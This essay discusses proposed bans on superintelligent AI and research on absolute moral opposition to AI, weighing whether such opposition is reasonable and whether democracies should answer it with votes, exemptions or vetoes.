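Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked at the White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Zvi, who signed it, Ball thinks any real version of the policy would need a global body with almost unchecked power, and that this would be worse than the danger. This objection is serious, especially for anyone who cares about democratic government. Scher and colleagues admit their own agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think it smaller than the risk on the present course. They also think a country that stopped alone would gain perhaps six months before a rival caught up, so starting with one country would not avoid the problem. Ball's critics reply that states have banned other unsafe technologies without such a central authority.

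Tegmark answered that people can call for a ban before they have worked out the details. Campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce, and he is right, because a factory inspector can see a child working but can't see what a company is training in a locked data centre.

Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written "never". He objected to a ban that lasts until somebody proves superintelligence safe, because he doesn't see how the research could go on in the meantime. This is a real difficulty, since scientists would probably have to study systems close to superintelligence before they could agree that it is safe, and a strict ban might stop anyone from building those systems. Zvi answers that nobody can strictly prove such a thing safe and that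 the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That standard would be easier to meet, but it leaves open how close to superintelligence researchers could go. A commenter on his post asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met both conditions. If none has, the ban might turn out to be permanent even though nobody voted for a permanent ban.

Legislators have since proposed bans of their own. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in Britain and the United States. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that the MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on September 8, 2026. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, but he would not ban AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy. Landes describes American legislation introduced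 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants both a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Congress could repeal a permanent ban on superintelligence, but no scientific finding would end it automatically. One voter could support the ban because they think superintelligence can't be controlled, and another because they think people should never create their own superiors. If researchers then learned how to control such a system, only the first voter would have a reason to ask for repeal.

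## Is opposition that no benefit would change unreasonable?

The voter who thinks people should never create their own superiors has a consequence-insensitive view: it would not change even if the consequences were good. Someone who thinks policy exists to make people's lives better may see this as a refusal to think, while others would say she simply has a moral principle.

To find out how common such views are, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues ran four studies, reported in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants were opposed, depending on the use, and most of these opponents said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. If 60% of opponents gave that answer, they would make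 up about 4% of the public for the least opposed use and 26% for the most opposed.

People who objected to one use also tended to object to the others. A single attitude explained the answers better than separate opinions about the risks and benefits of each use, although opponents mostly gave practical reasons. In a summary reposted by Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, one of the researchers concludes that when somebody gives three reasons against AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, "you're probably not watching someone think." This is too quick. A buyer who rejects a house because it is damp, expensive and far from her work hasn't stopped thinking if she still rejects it after the owner fixes the damp. The single attitude could also be a general distrust of AI companies, which is a belief about facts and could change with the evidence.

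The researchers also studied 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found at least as much moralising about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified food. Moralising about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. But headlines show what editors publish, which may differ from what readers believe.

The evidence about behaviour is more impressive. Some participants returned 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation (roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth) used AI 42% less. After so long, few people would have been trying to match their earlier answers. But some may have avoided AI because they doubted it would help.

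In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found that people distinguish sharply between uses. They asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, and each person rated 12 of them from 1 to 7. The averages ran from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Participants also judged whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. These five judgements predicted 91.4% of the variation in the averages, and risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%.

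People may call something risky because they already dislike it. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the judgements of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it. The five judgements still predicted 46.6% of the variation. This is compatible with a single underlying attitude. One person may be more hostile than her neighbour to every use of AI, while both think an AI with nuclear weapons is far worse than one that answers customers' questions.

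### Testing the word "never"

In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. They suggested that these values are rules about actions rather than judgements of outcomes. For example, people who hold a protected value about forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any forest.

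Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), applied the idea to a technology. In a representative American sample, 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks.

Like the Americans who told pollsters that superhuman AI should never be developed, these people may not have believed in the safety they were asked to imagine. Baron and Leshner (2000) allowed for this in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* by letting people answer that they could imagine exceptions but that none occur in the real world. Baron and Leshner don't count that answer as a true protected value, because a real exception ought to change the person's mind.

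They also tested how firmly people held their absolutes. In one experiment, Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's rubbish in a river. On average, students said that 57% of the actions were never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits. She then asked them to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable. The students came up with a counterexample for about half of their absolute answers but changed only about 10% of the answers. In later experiments, people were less likely to call a value absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

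Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge, which is true of some of them. In the first experiment, though, students kept about nine in ten of their absolute answers when challenged. The challenge was mild, since a student who couldn't think of a great enough benefit in a 20-minute interview might still have accepted one that somebody else described.

A differently worded question makes people look much more flexible. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems, then had them complete a sentence saying what would change their answer. Almost everyone named something. The sentence practically required a condition, so some absolutists probably named one anyway, while the wording "no matter how great the benefits" probably leads some people to sound more absolute than they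 are.

The conditions people name for accepting an AI can also be misleading. One participant would accept an AI that interviews applicants for government support if it only screened the applications and left the decisions to people. His condition concerns the AI's role, not its benefits, so he could still hold that no benefit would justify letting it decide. Participants gave more of these rule-like reasons for the uses they accepted least. They appeared in 30% of the answers about an AI primary school teacher, and one person wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary".

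The surveys therefore probably overstate how many people would reject AI whatever its benefits, but some people really would.

### Ignoring evidence or keeping a rule

Suppose an AI that reads scans would save 1,000 patients a year, and an objector says that she would oppose it even if it saved 100,000. The patients could fairly complain that she gives their lives no weight at all. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, provides a general argument for their side:

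1. To justify a moral norm, ask whether people would endorse it if they had no moral commitments to begin with.
2. Such people would still have nonmoral goals, such as staying alive.
3. They would endorse norms that help to satisfy everyone's nonmoral goals.
4. So a norm that frustrates those goals and serves no others is unjustified.

A ban on the scanner would fail this test if all it did was let patients die. The objector will reject step 1, because it removes her moral commitments before anyone has asked whether they are any good. Awkwardly, if all nonmoral goals count, so does a crowd's wish to watch a prisoner being tortured. Baron could answer that the prisoner's suffering matters far more, but a large enough crowd might still make the torture right.

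Most people don't think about torture that way, and the UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptional circumstances whatsoever to justify it. A minister may know exactly what information torture would produce and how many lives that would save, weigh that evidence, and still have a reason to refuse to authorise it. Baron and Leshner quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's related criticism that cost-benefit analysis leaves no room for norms that forbid trading higher goods for lower ones.

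Someone who opposes the scanner can be in the minister's position. If she denies that the AI finds more cancers and won't look at the trials, she is ignoring evidence. But she may accept the trials and still oppose the scanner because she follows a rule that a human being must make decisions about a patient's life. The survey question doesn't distinguish these two people, although only the first is making a mistake about the facts.

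Rules of this kind can still seem irrational, because following them can allow more of what they forbid. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for forests are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. Similarly, an opponent of autonomous weapons might refuse to use one even to destroy a factory that was about to produce thousands of them. She can answer that her rule is about what she may do and is not meant to minimize violations overall. By the same reasoning, a doctor might refuse to kill one patient even to stop a colleague from killing five, and few people would call him confused.

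Keeping a rule without exception can have better consequences than judging each case. Baron and Leshner cite the philosopher R. M. Hare for the view that people should keep some rules this way because they are bad at recognising the exceptions. Suppose a rule forbids commanders to let a weapon choose its own targets, and they are tempted to break it 1,000 times, ten of them justified. If they judge 90% of both the justified and the unjustified cases correctly, they will make nine justified exceptions and 99 unjustified ones. They should therefore make no exceptions unless a justified one does more than 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. Somebody who keeps the rule for this reason might well say in a survey that no benefit would change her mind, though she would drop the rule if commanders became much better judges.

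A strictly absolute rule is harder to defend when the stakes are extreme or the chance of breaking it is tiny. Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints think these constraints give way when enough lives are at stake. Someone who thought no benefit could justify any risk of punishing an innocent person would have to support closing every criminal court. The people in Baron and Leshner's experiments seem to have sensed this when they relaxed their absolute rules for unlikely harms.

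The comparison with torture also shows that an objector to AI needs to explain who is wronged and how. Torture has a victim, and everyone can say what the torturer does to him. An objector to AI judges can point to the defendant, who may have a right to be heard by another person. It is much less clear who is wronged when a man uses a chatbot to write a poem for his own amusement, if the developer trained it only on licensed work. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, agrees that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it actually is. The answer probably differs between the judge and the poem. An objector who is absolutely opposed to both should be able to say what they have in common, and why her rule doesn't also forbid a spelling checker.

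### Fear, disgust and truth

Opposition to a technology is easy to dismiss if it comes from a gut feeling. Scott and colleagues found that absolute opponents of genetically modified food were more easily disgusted than other people. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, thought that participants had used "disgusting" for almost anything unpleasant. They asked 130 students more precise questions, such as whether seeing a cockroach or stepping on dog dirt made them gag or feel "creeped out". Three to six weeks later, the students gave their views on genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research. Being easily creeped out predicted absolute opposition, but a tendency to feel sick did not. Inbar and Scott disputed this finding, and Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) defended it in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*.

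Whichever emotion is responsible, explaining the opposition by an emotion doesn't show that the opponents are wrong. Many people first learned that cruelty is wrong by feeling sick at the sight of it. Royzman and colleagues connect being creeped out with uncertainty about whether something is a threat, and that uncertainty is a sensible reaction to a technology that its makers can't fully predict. The connection also suggests that some apparent absolutists are really worried about risk.

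Explaining where a belief came from can still remove a reason for confidence in it. If a man learns that he believes his neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist told him so, he should stop believing it until he has some evidence, though the neighbour may still be a thief. An attitude to AI that stayed the same whatever the AI did would be suspect for the same reason. The single underlying attitude in Oldemburgo de Mello's studies is some evidence that people's attitudes are like this. But it counts against supporters too, because people who like every use of AI may be no more responsive to the details than people who hate every use.

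### A vote, an exemption or a veto

A reasonable objector can still be wrong, and a democracy has to decide how to respond to her before anyone has settled whether she is right.

The objector to the scanner is entitled to a vote, even if she would cast it the same way whatever the evidence. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, is uneasy about such votes. He calls a goal "moralistic" if people try to impose it on others regardless of those others' true interests. He thinks such goals may be prominent in voting because a vote does so little to serve the voter's own interests. The objector may never need a scan, and she loses nothing by voting as she does. That is a good reason to argue with her, and public hearings might change some minds, since Baron thinks moralistic values are often bundled with false beliefs and that reflection can weaken them. But it isn't a reason to count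 her vote for less. Citizens who vote to put an AI judge in every court also impose their view on others, and nobody could be trusted to decide whose reasons were good enough for the ballot.

A veto would give her far too much power. Baron and Leshner point out that one person who places infinite value on something can dominate any decision based on adding up values. If 999 residents would each accept $50 to put up with a new system and one says no sum would be enough, the average price is infinite. Two people with opposite absolute values can rule out every option, just as rival vetoes over the old and new grids would. Baron and Leshner add that negotiators sometimes claim absolute values as a ploy, which a veto would reward. A democracy can still adopt an absolute rule, as many have on torture, but only if many people agree to it.

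An exemption lets her keep her rule without imposing it on everyone else. The Abortion Act 1967 allows British doctors and nurses to refuse to take part in abortions on grounds of conscience, except where treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. A hospital could similarly let a radiologist work without AI as long as this didn't harm her patients, and an army could let an officer refuse to launch autonomous weapons. People who object to AI making decisions about them have a claim too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they don't have to prove that their conscience requires it.

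When an exemption depends on conscience, the law may favour the most rigid objectors. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the exemption from military service covered people who opposed all war, but not those who objected only to a war they considered unjust. The same rule for AI would excuse a doctor who rejected every medical AI, but compel a doctor who rejected only one badly tested product to use it. That seems backwards, since the second doctor may have noticed a danger to patients. The hospital can meet her objection by testing the product properly, but until it does, her claim to refuse is at least as good as the first doctor's.

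Exemptions become expensive when many people want them. If 2% of defendants in a court that hears 10,000 cases a year ask for a human judge, the court needs human judges for 200 cases. If 40% ask, it needs them for 4,000 and has to run two systems. The court could ask objectors to accept a somewhat longer wait, which would discourage people with only a mild preference, but it couldn't fairly make them wait so long in custody that the right became worthless.

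No household can opt out of the grid AI, but parliament can ask how much worse off everyone would be if it set the order of power cuts itself, for the sake of those who object to a machine choosing. If parliament's rota would add only ten minutes of blackout a year for each home, parliament would have a good reason to adopt it, even if most members thought the objection mistaken. If the rota would cut off people on ventilators whom the AI would have spared, parliament could fairly refuse. It should then tell the objector honestly that it has overruled her, and she would remain free to campaign for repeal.
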